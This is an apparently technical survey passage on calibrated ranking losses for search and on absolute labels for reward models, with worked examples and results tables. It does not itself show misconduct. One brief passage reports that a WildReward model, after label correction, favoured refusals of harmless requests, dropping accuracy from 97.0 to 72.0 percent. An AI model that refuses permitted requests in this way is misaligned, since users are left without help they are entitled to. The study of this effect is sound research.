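The methods differ in how much an engineer can adjust the balance between ranking and calibration. Changing α in the weighted sum gives a wide range of compromises. The two-output method stays close to the best calibration at every setting, because the pointwise loss always trains the output in use. Every setting of the virtual-document method gives close to the best ranking. On Web30K, ranking hardly changed over a wide range of y₀ values around the best one for calibration, so an engineer could choose y₀ for calibration alone.

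### Why the summed losses conflict

Suppose two documents for the same query have click probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The logistic loss is lowest when each score equals the logarithm of the odds of a click, so the gap between the scores should be

log(0.2/0.8) − log(0.1/0.9) = −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81

The softmax loss is lowest when exp(s) is proportional to the click probability, so the gap should be

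log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

No pair of scores satisfies both. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues identify this conflict as the reason why a weighted sum can't give the best of both losses. The size of the conflict depends on how likely clicks are:

| Click probabilities | Best gap for logistic loss | Best gap for softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.694 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.79 | 0.69 |

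When clicks are rare, the odds and the probability of a click are nearly the same, so the two losses almost agree. This may be one reason the weighted sum worked well on ads.

Squared error conflicts with softmax more severely. For a document with a grade of 0, squared error is lowest at a score of 0, while softmax pushes the score down without limit. Nearly all of Istella's documents have a grade of 0, which probably explains why the weighted sum predicted grades so poorly there.

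RankNet doesn't conflict with logistic loss in this way. It learns only from pairs in which one document got a click and the other didn't. If clicks are independent, only the more popular document gets a click with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and only the less popular one does with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The score gap that minimizes RankNet's loss is therefore log(0.18/0.08) = 0.81, the same as for logistic loss.

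*A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that pairwise and logistic losses always have different optimal solutions. The proof is mistaken because it includes pairs with equal labels, which the pairwise loss leaves out. In the example, the proof would require σ(gap) = 0.18, a gap of about −1.5, which would rank the less popular document first.

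The two losses can still trade off in practice, even though they share an optimum. A real model can't predict every click probability exactly, and the losses may penalize the same errors differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, RankNet alone ranked slightly better than RankNet plus logistic loss.

### Making the losses compatible

To remove the conflict, Bai and colleagues replace exp with the sigmoid function in the softmax loss:

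ListCE = −(1/C) Σ yᵢ log [σ(sᵢ) / Σ σ(sⱼ)]

where C is the sum of the labels. In the example, this loss is lowest when σ(s) for the first document is twice that for the second. The logistic loss is lowest when the two values are 0.2 and 0.1, which also satisfies this condition. Adding ListCE to the logistic loss therefore doesn't pull the scores away from the right probabilities. Bai and colleagues call the combination *regression compatible ranking*.

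The logistic loss is still necessary. ListCE alone gives predictions of 0.2 and 0.1 the same loss as 0.8 and 0.4, because it depends only on their ratio. Each query can then have its own multiplier, which harms comparisons between queries as much as a prompt offset does.

The agreement is only approximate when lists can have several clicks, because dividing by C gives each click in such a list less weight. If clicks in the example are independent, the best ratio under ListCE is 2.11 instead of 2. Without the division, the agreement would be exact.

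Bai and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with relevant-or-irrelevant labels.

| Method | Web30K NDCG | Web30K log loss | Yahoo NDCG | Yahoo log loss | Istella NDCG | Istella log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.685 | 0.430 | 0.656 | 0.0612 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.458 | 0.610 | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.684 | 0.0628 |
| Logistic + softmax | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.701 | 0.463 | 0.686 | 0.0643 |
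| Logistic + ListCE | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.0634 |

The compatible combination ranked best on all three datasets. Its log loss was also lower than that of logistic plus softmax, by about 9 percent on Yahoo, 3 percent on Web30K and 1 percent on Istella. Relevant documents make up 78, 49 and 4 percent of these datasets, respectively, so the improvement in log loss was largest where the theory predicts the most conflict.

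The combined models' ranking advantage over plain logistic loss is slightly smaller than the table shows, because Bai and colleagues tuned the logistic model for the lowest log loss and the combined models for the best NDCG.

They also tested both combinations on YouTube search, where a model trained with logistic loss predicts clicks. Adding softmax raised NDCG by 0.15 percent but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), which measures how well the model separates clicked from unclicked results, by 0.37 percent. That drop ruled it out for live use. Adding ListCE instead raised NDCG by 0.13 percent and AUCPR by 0.22 percent, with only a slight increase in log loss. In a test on millions of users, the ListCE version increased the click rate on search results by 0.66 percent and reduced abandoned searches by 0.31 percent, and YouTube then deployed it.

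Sheng and colleagues similarly argue that adding a ranking loss directly means the output is no longer a click probability. Their model gives each ad two numbers, one for a click and one for no click. The difference between them determines the click probability, while the listwise loss compares each number with the corresponding number for other ads. Adding a constant to both of an ad's numbers changes these comparisons but not its click probability, so training has some room to reduce the ranking loss without disturbing calibration. In their tests, this improved both ranking and calibration over a weighted sum of losses.

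### Moving calibration into a separate module

Zhang and colleagues, who developed their method for video search at Kuaishou, have a practical objection to weighted sums as well as the mathematical one. A pairwise or listwise loss needs all the results for a query in the same training batch. These results share a user and a context, so the batch contains many similar examples. But training usually works better when all the examples are shuffled individually.

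Their solution uses scores that the live search engine has already calculated. When a user searches, the system records the scores and clicks for the whole list. Later, the training algorithm can take one video from that list and compare its new score with the old scores of the others. For a clicked video with new score s, the loss is

−Σ log σ(s − s̃ⱼ)

where s̃ⱼ is the recorded score of video j and the sum runs over the videos that the user didn't click. An unclicked video gets the same kind of loss in the other direction. If the old model ranked the list badly, the loss is larger and the correction is stronger, so Zhang and colleagues call the method *self-boosted*.

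A separate calibration module then converts the ranker's prediction into a final probability. It uses a curve of 100 straight segments that never slopes downward. A small neural network sets the segments' heights from information about the user and the search. The network receives no information about individual videos, so the module can change how videos from different searches compare, but not the order of videos within a search. The module trains on log loss, and this training doesn't update the ranker, so calibration can't damage the ranking.

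The ranker still trains on a weighted sum of the logistic and self-boosted losses. The calibration module corrects any error this causes in the probabilities, but both losses are still computed from the same score.

Zhang and colleagues compared most of the methods in this section on the same data. They trained each model on about 1.9 billion examples from five days of searches and tested it on the sixth day. The last column divides predicted clicks by actual clicks, so the ideal is 1.

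| Method | Grouped AUC | Log loss | Predicted / actual clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.6076 | 0.5612 | 1.02 |
| RankNet | 0.6110 | 2.7337 | 7.83 |
| Softmax (ListNet) | 0.6107 | 2.9845 | 8.13 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.6107 | 0.5627 | 1.04 |
| Logistic + RankNet | 0.6089 | 0.5623 | 0.98 |
| Logistic + softmax | 0.6095 | 0.5621 | 1.03 |
| Two outputs | 0.6082 | 0.5615 | 1.02 |
| Virtual document | 0.6105 | 0.5678 | 1.15 |
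| Sheng and colleagues' two numbers | 0.6102 | 0.5619 | 0.99 |
| Logistic + ListCE | 0.6107 | 0.5615 | 0.99 |
| Self-boosted | 0.6118 | 0.5610 | 1.01 |

The results match Yan and colleagues' description of their three methods, with the virtual document giving better ranking and the two outputs giving better calibration. But the virtual document predicted 15 percent too many clicks, which would be unacceptable in an auction. Platt scaling was again a strong competitor. Applied to softmax, it gave better ranking than logistic plus softmax, with nearly the same log loss.

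The self-boosted method had the best ranking and log loss, although its lead over logistic plus ListCE was small. Shuffling probably explains little of the ranking gain. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the data for an ordinary logistic model, its NDCG rose by only 0.0002. The self-boosted ranker's NDCG was 0.0036 higher than that of logistic plus RankNet, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing new scores with old ones. The calibration module lowered log loss only from 0.5614 to 0.5610, but it cut calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0045.

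### Why large text rankers are harder to calibrate

All the public datasets above describe each document with a few hundred precalculated numbers, such as counts of matching words. Modern text rankers instead run a language model on the text of the query and document. *Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why calibrated losses don't transfer easily to these models. First, Web30K and Istella each have about 20,000 training queries, but text collections with graded labels often have fewer than 100. Second, large models need so much memory that only a small part of each query's document list fits in a training step.

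To test this, Yu and colleagues used two text collections from evaluation campaigns, TREC with 97 training queries and NTCIR with 48. They started with a ranker based on BERT, a small language model, that had already been trained extensively on search data. Further training with the virtual-document loss lowered its NDCG for the top ten results from 0.494 to 0.422 on TREC and from 0.337 to 0.268 on NTCIR. Platt scaling predicted the grades more accurately on both collections.

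This doesn't mean that the loss is unsuitable for text. With so few queries, the training may simply have spoiled a good ranker.

Yu and colleagues instead have a larger language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, explain whether the document is relevant to the query. They sample several explanations and merge them, adding a sentence only if it differs enough from those already included. A BERT ranker then scores the document using only the merged explanation as input. If Llama 2 is uncertain, its explanations should disagree, which should move the ranker's score toward the middle.

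In one version, the larger model decides whether the document is relevant and explains its decision. In the other, it argues both for and against relevance. The table shows the results on TREC, where grades run from 0 to 3.

| Method | NDCG, top ten | Calibration error | Squared error | Class-balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ranker | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.773 | 1.205 |
| Existing ranker, then Platt scaling | 0.494 | 0.125 | 0.684 | 1.141 |
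| Existing ranker, virtual-document loss | 0.422 | 0.221 | 0.721 | 1.093 |
| Plain BERT, virtual-document loss | 0.327 | 0.266 | 0.785 | 1.253 |
| Explanations of one decision | 0.529 | 0.067 | 0.602 | 0.996 |
| Explanations for and against | 0.534 | 0.428 | 0.832 | 0.862 |

The explanation rankers started from plain BERT and were trained with the same virtual-document loss and labels as the model in the fourth row, so their improvement over that model comes from the explanations. Yu and colleagues also tried three other losses and found that most of the improvement in calibration didn't depend on the loss.

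They prefer the last measure in the table, which calculates the error separately for each true grade and then averages the results, because most documents have low grades and a model that always predicts a low grade can have a small ordinary error. But this class-balanced error can penalize correct predictions. If half of a group of similar documents have a grade of 0 and the other half have a grade of 2, the right expected grade is 1, but predicting 1 gives an error of 1 for both grades.

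On TREC, the explanations for and against relevance had a larger ordinary calibration error and squared error than the existing ranker, so the evidence that they improve calibration is weaker than their class-balanced error suggests. Explanations of one decision improved every measure in the table. On NTCIR, both versions predicted grades more accurately than Platt scaling, but neither clearly improved the ranking. The method requires a large model to write several long outputs for every document, which Yu and colleagues consider too slow for live search.

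### Making groups of documents comparable

Some rerankers use a large language model to read a group of documents and write out their order. The model can't read hundreds of documents at once, so it sorts overlapping groups one after another, which is slow. If the model scored each document instead, the search engine could score each group once and sort all the documents together, but the scores would have to be comparable between groups.

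Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, train one model to give each document two scores. The *list-view* score uses the whole group of documents, and the *point-view* score uses only the query and that document. They train both scores with RankNet on rankings written by GPT models. A further loss encourages the list-view scores to follow the order of the point-view scores, including between documents for different queries in the same batch. They apply this loss only when the point-view scores are spread out enough to be informative.

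The full method averaged an NDCG of 56.8 out of 100 for the top ten results across ten search datasets, compared with 52.1 without the calibration loss and 55.3 using point-view scores alone. RankZephyr, a reranker that writes out the order, scored 54.8 and took about 23 times as long.

This solves the merging problem from metasearch. The groups are like different engines answering one query, and the point-view score is like the central formula that puts their results on a common scale. Comparisons between different queries evidently helped training, since removing them from the calibration loss lowered the average NDCG to 52.9. But nothing in the method makes the point-view scores comparable across queries, because RankNet trains them only within each query. Ren and colleagues measured only NDCG, which doesn't test whether they are comparable.

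### Choosing a method

An engineer should first check that the labels provide a scale shared by all queries. Clicks and relevance grades can provide one, but pairwise preferences can't.

If the model will train once on a fixed dataset, the easiest option is to train with the best ranking loss and then fit a curve to held-out labels. Platt scaling, which fits such a curve, came close to the specialized losses in all three direct comparisons on search data with thousands of queries or more. If the remaining error differs from query to query, the curve can use information about the query, as in Zhang and colleagues' module. Borisyuk and colleagues train each output of LinkedIn's calibration layer independently, with its own labels. With fewer than 100 labeled queries, a simple curve is also safer than retraining a large ranker.

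Continuous training is a stronger reason to include calibration in the loss, because a calibration curve can't fix a ranking that score drift has damaged. The choice of loss depends on which error does more harm.

If order matters more, the virtual document is a good choice. The engineer can choose the y₀ that gives the lowest calibration error on held-out data, and should also compare total predicted clicks with total actual clicks. A curve fitted afterwards can correct an error that is the same for all queries.

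If the scale of the scores matters more, as it does in an auction, the engineer can start with a pointwise model, add a ranking loss with a very small weight, and increase that weight until calibration becomes unacceptable. With yes-or-no labels, ListCE works better with logistic loss than softmax does, especially if positive labels are common. RankNet is also compatible with logistic loss in theory, but it ranked less well than ListCE in the comparison at Kuaishou. With graded labels, using two outputs is safer than adding softmax to squared error.

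## Giving reward models labels with an absolute meaning

The calibrated search rankers learned from clicks and relevance grades, which give each document its own value. Preference pairs only compare responses with each other, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

Preference labels don't show how good a response is in absolute terms. This is the main obstacle to using calibrated ranking for reward models, and a different loss can't overcome it if the labels stay the same. Suppose a developer labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, then trains with squared error, a pointwise loss. The average label is 0.5 for every pair, so training pulls the average score for two good responses and the average score for two bad ones towards the same level. *ToolRM* (2025) uses a penalty to keep rewards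 centered on zero, which has the same limitation because it sets a level without using any information about quality.

### Comparing each response with a fixed standard

For a reward model, the equivalent of the virtual document in search is an imaginary response that only just meets a fixed standard, such as being accurate enough to send to a customer. Annotators would have to judge whether each real response meets that standard, as well as which response they prefer.

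If the imaginary response has a score of 0, the loss for one pair becomes

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − Σ [tᵢ log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ))]

where the sum covers both responses, and tᵢ is 1 if response i passes and 0 if it fails. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the logistic loss on the pass-or-fail labels, which does depend on the prompt offset.

Suppose the chosen response passes and scores 1, and the rejected one fails and scores −1. The Bradley-Terry term is 0.13 and the pass-or-fail terms add up to 0.63. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry term unchanged but raises the pass-or-fail total to 2.15, because the model now gives the failing response a high probability of passing. Subtracting 3 from both original scores has the same effect on the loss.

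The two parts of the loss can favor different gaps between scores. If the first response passes 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, the logistic loss favors a gap of 0.81, which implies that people prefer the first response 69 percent of the time. If they actually prefer it 90 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss favors a gap of 2.20. Replacing σ(rᵢ) with σ(arᵢ + b) in the logistic loss reduces this conflict. Both a and b must be the same for every prompt. Otherwise, b could cancel any constant added to a prompt's scores, and their absolute level would again be arbitrary.

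The standard also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. If 99 percent of responses pass, the labels hardly distinguish between prompts.

Annotators sometimes make absolute judgements that are not used to train the reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) let annotators mark a pair as "neither response is valid" instead of choosing a winner, but excluded these judgements from the dataset. A Bradley-Terry loss can't use them, but the loss above could treat both responses as failures.

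### Labels of good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a similar idea with three quality levels. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and the final score is the average rating under those probabilities. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = Σ p(s⁺) p(s⁻), summed over all ratings with s⁺ > s⁻

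Even on this limited scale, training only on pairs doesn't determine how high or low the ratings should be. If a model puts all its probability on a rating of 9 for one response and 8 for the other, it gives the first a preference probability of 1. It would give the same preference probability if the ratings were 2 and 1.

To set the level, the paper labels each response good, normal or bad, and assigns ratings 7 to 9 to good ones, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 1 to 3 to bad ones. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is normal, the basic version counts only the probability that the chosen response's rating is between 7 and 9 and the rejected one's is between 4 and 6. The final version counts a wider range of rating pairs, so that training keeps rewarding a larger gap between the two ratings.

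With these labels, the calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percent on RewardBench responses sorted into the three levels. This is relevant because a prompt offset can move a response into the wrong level.

In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. The model trained without level labels generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Training with level labels moved the good responses' scores to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones' to between 1 and 3. This makes a score easier to interpret, but a filter that keeps the highest-scoring responses would select much the same ones from this set with either model. Ordinary responses would be a better test because they are harder to separate.

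Accuracy at ranking responses within a prompt rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on questions with verifiable answers but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. The paper suggests the labels caused these mixed results, since an AI model had assigned them with only simple manual corrections.

More careful labels for 31,000 role-playing examples raised pairwise accuracy from 71.3 to 72.1 percent. When the training data also included an equal amount of general preference data without level labels, the labels raised accuracy from 74.4 to 75.8 percent. A developer can therefore benefit from such labels without labeling the quality of every response in a preference dataset.

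### Training with correct, permuted and omitted averages

Numerical ratings give both the order of the responses to a prompt and their overall level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the two to measure how much the level helps in selecting responses from a pool.

Suppose a prompt has n responses with rewards rᵢ and human ratings hᵢ, and let eᵢ = rᵢ − hᵢ be the error for each. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

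(1/n) Σ eᵢ² = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar means the average over the prompt's responses. The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and rewards of 3 and 2, the errors are −1 and 0. The average squared error is 0.5, with 0.25 from each part.

They trained three versions of the same reward model. The first used the full squared error with correct averages. The second, a permuted control, replaced h̄ with the average rating of a different, random prompt, so every prompt still had a target average, but an incorrect one. The third omitted the second part of the loss, so a prompt offset had no effect on training.

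Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They ran each version five times and selected the top 30 percent of responses to 1,123 new prompts. The table shows the average human rating of the selected responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

| Training averages | Rating, 1.7B parameters | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Rating, 0.6B parameters | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
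|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Permuted | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Omitted | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

With 1.7 billion parameters, including correct averages instead of omitting them raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection gives a rating of 2.85, and the model's advantage over it grew by about a third. The improvement appeared in all five runs and at both model sizes.

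The version without averages ranked responses within prompts slightly better at both sizes. A developer who chose among these models by pairwise accuracy would pick it and get a worse filter. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of off-the-shelf reward models, because the three versions started from the same model and used the same responses.

The larger model trained with correct averages still selected better responses than the other two after reference centering, which removes any offset, so the prompt level does not explain all of its advantage. It did not rank pairs better than the version without averages, so it had probably learned more useful score gaps between responses. All three versions also used training settings chosen for full squared error, which may have helped the version with correct averages.

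### Training on pairs with ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the experiment with 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses also have ratings. They added three other training methods and tested all the models on the 378 HelpSteer prompts used in the centering experiments.

| Training method | Rating, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Rating, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
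| Ratings, correct averages | 3.222 | 0.681 | 3.195 | 0.691 |
| Ratings, permuted averages | 3.144 | 0.664 | 3.010 | 0.678 |
| Ratings, omitted averages | 3.162 | 0.650 | 3.107 | 0.643 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 | 2.989 | 0.632 |
| Bradley-Terry with rating margin | 3.072 | 0.668 | 3.032 | 0.656 |
| Squared error on 1 for chosen, 0 for rejected | 3.054 | 0.629 | 2.956 | 0.611 |

Selection was again best when the averages were correct. The larger model led Bradley-Terry by 0.180 points, although the two were about equally good at choosing the best of four responses to a prompt, where they differed by 0.016 points with an interval that includes zero.

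The prompt averages account for about a third of the 0.180-point lead over Bradley-Terry. Like Bradley-Terry, the version without the averages has no information about the prompt level, yet it still led by 0.120 points. Those 0.120 points must come from other differences, such as the size of the rating gaps or the training settings. Adding the rating gap to the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin recovered only a small part of them.

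The last row confirms that a pointwise loss doesn't help much when the labels have no absolute meaning. With labels of 1 and 0, the larger model selected responses about as well as the Bradley-Terry model did.

The averages helped even though HelpSteer2 ratings have almost no between-prompt variance beyond chance. A pair of responses rated 4 and 4 is better than a pair rated 1 and 1, even if neither average would predict the rating of another response to the same prompt. The rating gap is zero for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them, but a model trained on the correct averages learns what good and bad responses look like.

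The split also suggests a way to combine preferences with ratings without the conflict that affects softmax and logistic losses in search:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ(r̄ − h̄)²

For a single pair, the first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their average, so one pair of scores can minimize both. In practice, the two terms would share a neural network and could still compete for its capacity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the average only together with rating gaps, so the benefit of combining these two terms is unknown.

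### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

A developer who used ratings to get absolute labels would lose some ranking accuracy if ratings were much worse than preferences for teaching a model to order responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the two on matched data. Annotators rated both responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt from 0 to 4, then recorded which one they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

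| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Ratings were as good as preferences on this benchmark, and using both was slightly better. The preferences added some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. Overall, though, the two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and rating difference.

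Training a reward model on preferences after ratings can undo what it learned about the absolute level of its scores. Wang and colleagues note that their rating model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4. They trained their best model on preferences after ratings, then improved it by extrapolating the change in its weights. Its scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Keeping an error term for the ratings in the loss during preference training would discourage this drift.

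Wang and colleagues recommend using rating models to filter data with an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models only to pick the best responses to each prompt. This advice fits the Poolwise results, but the evidence they give for it is weak. They call the rating model well calibrated mainly because its scores stay within the rating scale, which would also be true of a model that gave every response a 3.

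### Learning from users' reactions

Chatbot users often show what they think of a response in their next message, and these reactions are the closest equivalent of clicks in search. Peng and colleagues used reactions from the WildChat dataset to train WildReward. They had a language model sort the reactions into explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). After removing unclear reactions, they had about 186,000 labeled responses.

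These numbers have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. Peng and colleagues therefore used *ordinal regression*, which trains the model to answer three yes-or-no questions about each label y: is it above 1, above 2 and above 3? The loss is the sum of three logistic losses:

L = −Σ [I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3

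where I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The final score is the expected label:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Adding a different offset to the scores for each prompt would make these probabilities wrong, so this loss does set the absolute level of the scores.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the scores were comparable across conversations by pooling 948 new responses, each with a positive or negative reaction. WildReward had a clearly higher AUC on this pool than conventional reward models. Its error in the calibration test described earlier was 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM, but that test doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts, because prompt offsets cancel.

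Even the AUC result may exaggerate the benefit of ordinal regression, because the test used the same source of conversations and the same kind of labels as WildReward's training, while the other models had learned from different data. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, WildReward selected responses with an average human rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models, so training on absolute labels gave it no visible advantage there.

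User reactions can also reflect things besides quality. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 percent contained no clear feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. If programmers report errors more often than people who ask for poems, coding answers will get lower labels than equally good poems, and the reward model will learn a prompt offset from the labels themselves.

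Refusals show how sensitive the model is to such problems. Users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected the labels of about 572 such responses. In test cases where refusing was right, the correction raised the smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. But it also lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0 to 72.0 percent, which means the model then favored refusals too often.

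Votes on Reddit have a similar problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between posts accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the logarithm of vote counts. Adjusting for each post's exposure reduced this to 39 percent, so some of the apparent difference in quality between posts was a difference in audience size.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators can also provide information about levels by comparing responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model still applies:

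P(y₁ for x₁ preferred to y₂ for x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂))

When two responses answer different prompts, the prompt offsets no longer cancel, and they change the difference in scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂). In the first example of a prompt offset, the better response to prompt A scores 5.1 and the better response to prompt B scores 1.2, so the model predicts that people prefer A's response 98 percent of the time. Adding 10 to B's scores lowers the prediction to 0.2 percent. Enough comparisons to connect all the prompts would determine every score up to a harmless constant shared by all prompts.

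Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason. They prove that two responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than two responses to the same prompt. Larger differences are easier to judge, so the labels should be more accurate.

For instance, suppose the quality of responses to the same prompt has a variance of 1, and the average quality of responses also varies between prompts with a variance of 1. The difference in quality between two responses then has a variance of 2 if they answer the same prompt and 4 if they answer different prompts. In Sun and colleagues' model of annotators, comparing responses to different prompts instead of the same prompt raises the share of correct labels from about 67.5 to 72.5 percent.

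The proof assumes that two comparisons are equally easy if the difference in quality is the same. People may find it much harder to compare a poem with an answer about tax than to compare two poems. They may also disagree about what the comparison means, because a modest answer to a hard question can be more impressive than a perfect answer to an easy one.

Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses across prompts produced better reward models than making the same number of comparisons within prompts. Their main experiment used 40,000 comparisons, six language models and two datasets of Anthropic dialogues. The gains were largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and small when the within-prompt comparisons were between the best and worst of ten responses.

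The experiments don't show whether people could make these comparisons, because existing reward models replaced human annotators. If those models had arbitrary prompt offsets, the simulated preferences across prompts reflected them. Sun and colleagues also judged the new reward models by how well they picked the best of 500 responses to the same prompt. That test shows that the comparisons improved ranking within prompts, but not whether they made scores comparable across prompts.

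### Pointwise scores trained on pairs

Several recent reward models score each response separately but learn only from preference pairs. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads one response, writes a critique and then gives a score. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected responses four times each. In the main version, each score for the chosen response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average score, and each score for the rejected response earns a reward if it is below the chosen response's average.

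Suppose the chosen response scores 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the rejected one scores 5, 7, 4 and 6. Their averages are 7.25 and 5.5, so all eight scores earn a reward. If we subtract 3 from every score, all eight still earn a reward. The training therefore does not determine the prompt offset, and neither does the Bradley-Terry loss.

Song and colleagues say the scores are comparable across candidate sets, but their explanation applies only to responses to the same prompt. *PaTaRM* (2025) also compares responses within a prompt and presents the lack of absolute labels as an advantage. "Pointwise" here describes how the model scores responses, not what its labels measure.

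This kind of training is useful for ranking. Song and colleagues trained several models with 32 billion parameters on about 21,000 preference pairs. Their method averaged 77.1 percent on two benchmarks, compared with 71.6 for Bradley-Terry, and it was nearly as accurate as a model that reads both responses together. Writing a critique contributed to the gain, since a smaller version scored 2.4 points lower without it. Scoring eight responses separately takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28.

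A language model may have a rough idea of what 3 or 8 out of 10 means before training on pairs begins. That could explain why the 9-point model above separated clearly good responses from bad ones without level labels. Training on pairs doesn't protect this understanding, so a developer who relies on it should measure it with outside labels.

### Whether annotators use the same standard

Absolute labels are useful across prompts only if annotators apply roughly the same standard to each prompt. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 give conflicting evidence on whether they do. Differences between prompts account for 24 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings in the HelpSteer training data, but only 2 percent in HelpSteer2. These figures come from 7,485 and 10,160 prompts, respectively, so the similar gap in the smaller validation sets was not due to sampling error.

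One possible cause is that HelpSteer2's annotators judged responses to the same prompt partly against each other, while HelpSteer's rated each response independently. In HelpSteer2, the second response was rated more helpful than the first in 39.3 percent of cases and less helpful in 33.9 percent. This could be due to the order of rating or to better models producing the second response. The datasets also have different annotators and sources of responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they can't separate these causes.

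Individual annotators also make many errors. *Reliability* is the share of variance in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator at 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method.

Published agreement figures can hide this. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement among Wang and colleagues' annotators was 0.49 for the original preference judgements. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, then removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the higher number doesn't mean that people agree this well on ordinary pairs.

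When annotators differ in strictness, how a developer assigns them to responses determines which comparisons those differences distort. Suppose the responses to prompt J deserve ratings of 3 and 2, and those to prompt K deserve 2 and 1. If an annotator who always rates one point too low rates both of J's responses, and an accurate annotator rates both of K's, both prompts get ratings of 2 and 1. The ratings still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, but they no longer reflect that J's responses are better on average.

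Now suppose the strict annotator rates J's first response and K's second, and the accurate annotator rates the other two. J's ratings become 2 and 2, and K's become 2 and 0. J's average is still one point higher than K's, but J's two responses now look equally good.

A developer who needs both properties can therefore collect labels in two ways. For comparisons, the same person should judge all the responses to a prompt, so that their strictness cancels out. For absolute ratings, the developer should assign annotators to prompts at random and show them one response at a time. If all annotators rate some of the same responses, the developer can estimate how strict each one is and correct their other ratings.

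## Using reward scores in best-of-n selection

Removing prompt offsets doesn't change the result of plain best-of-n selection, which depends only on how the scores rank responses to the same prompt. Developers can easily overestimate how accurate that ranking is.

### An audit of best-of-four selection

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge, which means a language model that reads a response and writes down a rating, here from 0 to 100. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from similar versions of Llama, and each response had a reference score from 0 to 1. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain the judge's choices captured:

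recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average reference score of the responses chosen that way.

The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, which many developers would find acceptable. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both, the correlation fell to 0.27. The overall correlation was higher because 81 percent of the variance in reference scores, and 74 percent in ratings, was between prompts. Recovery was 21.0 percent, and the judge picked the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

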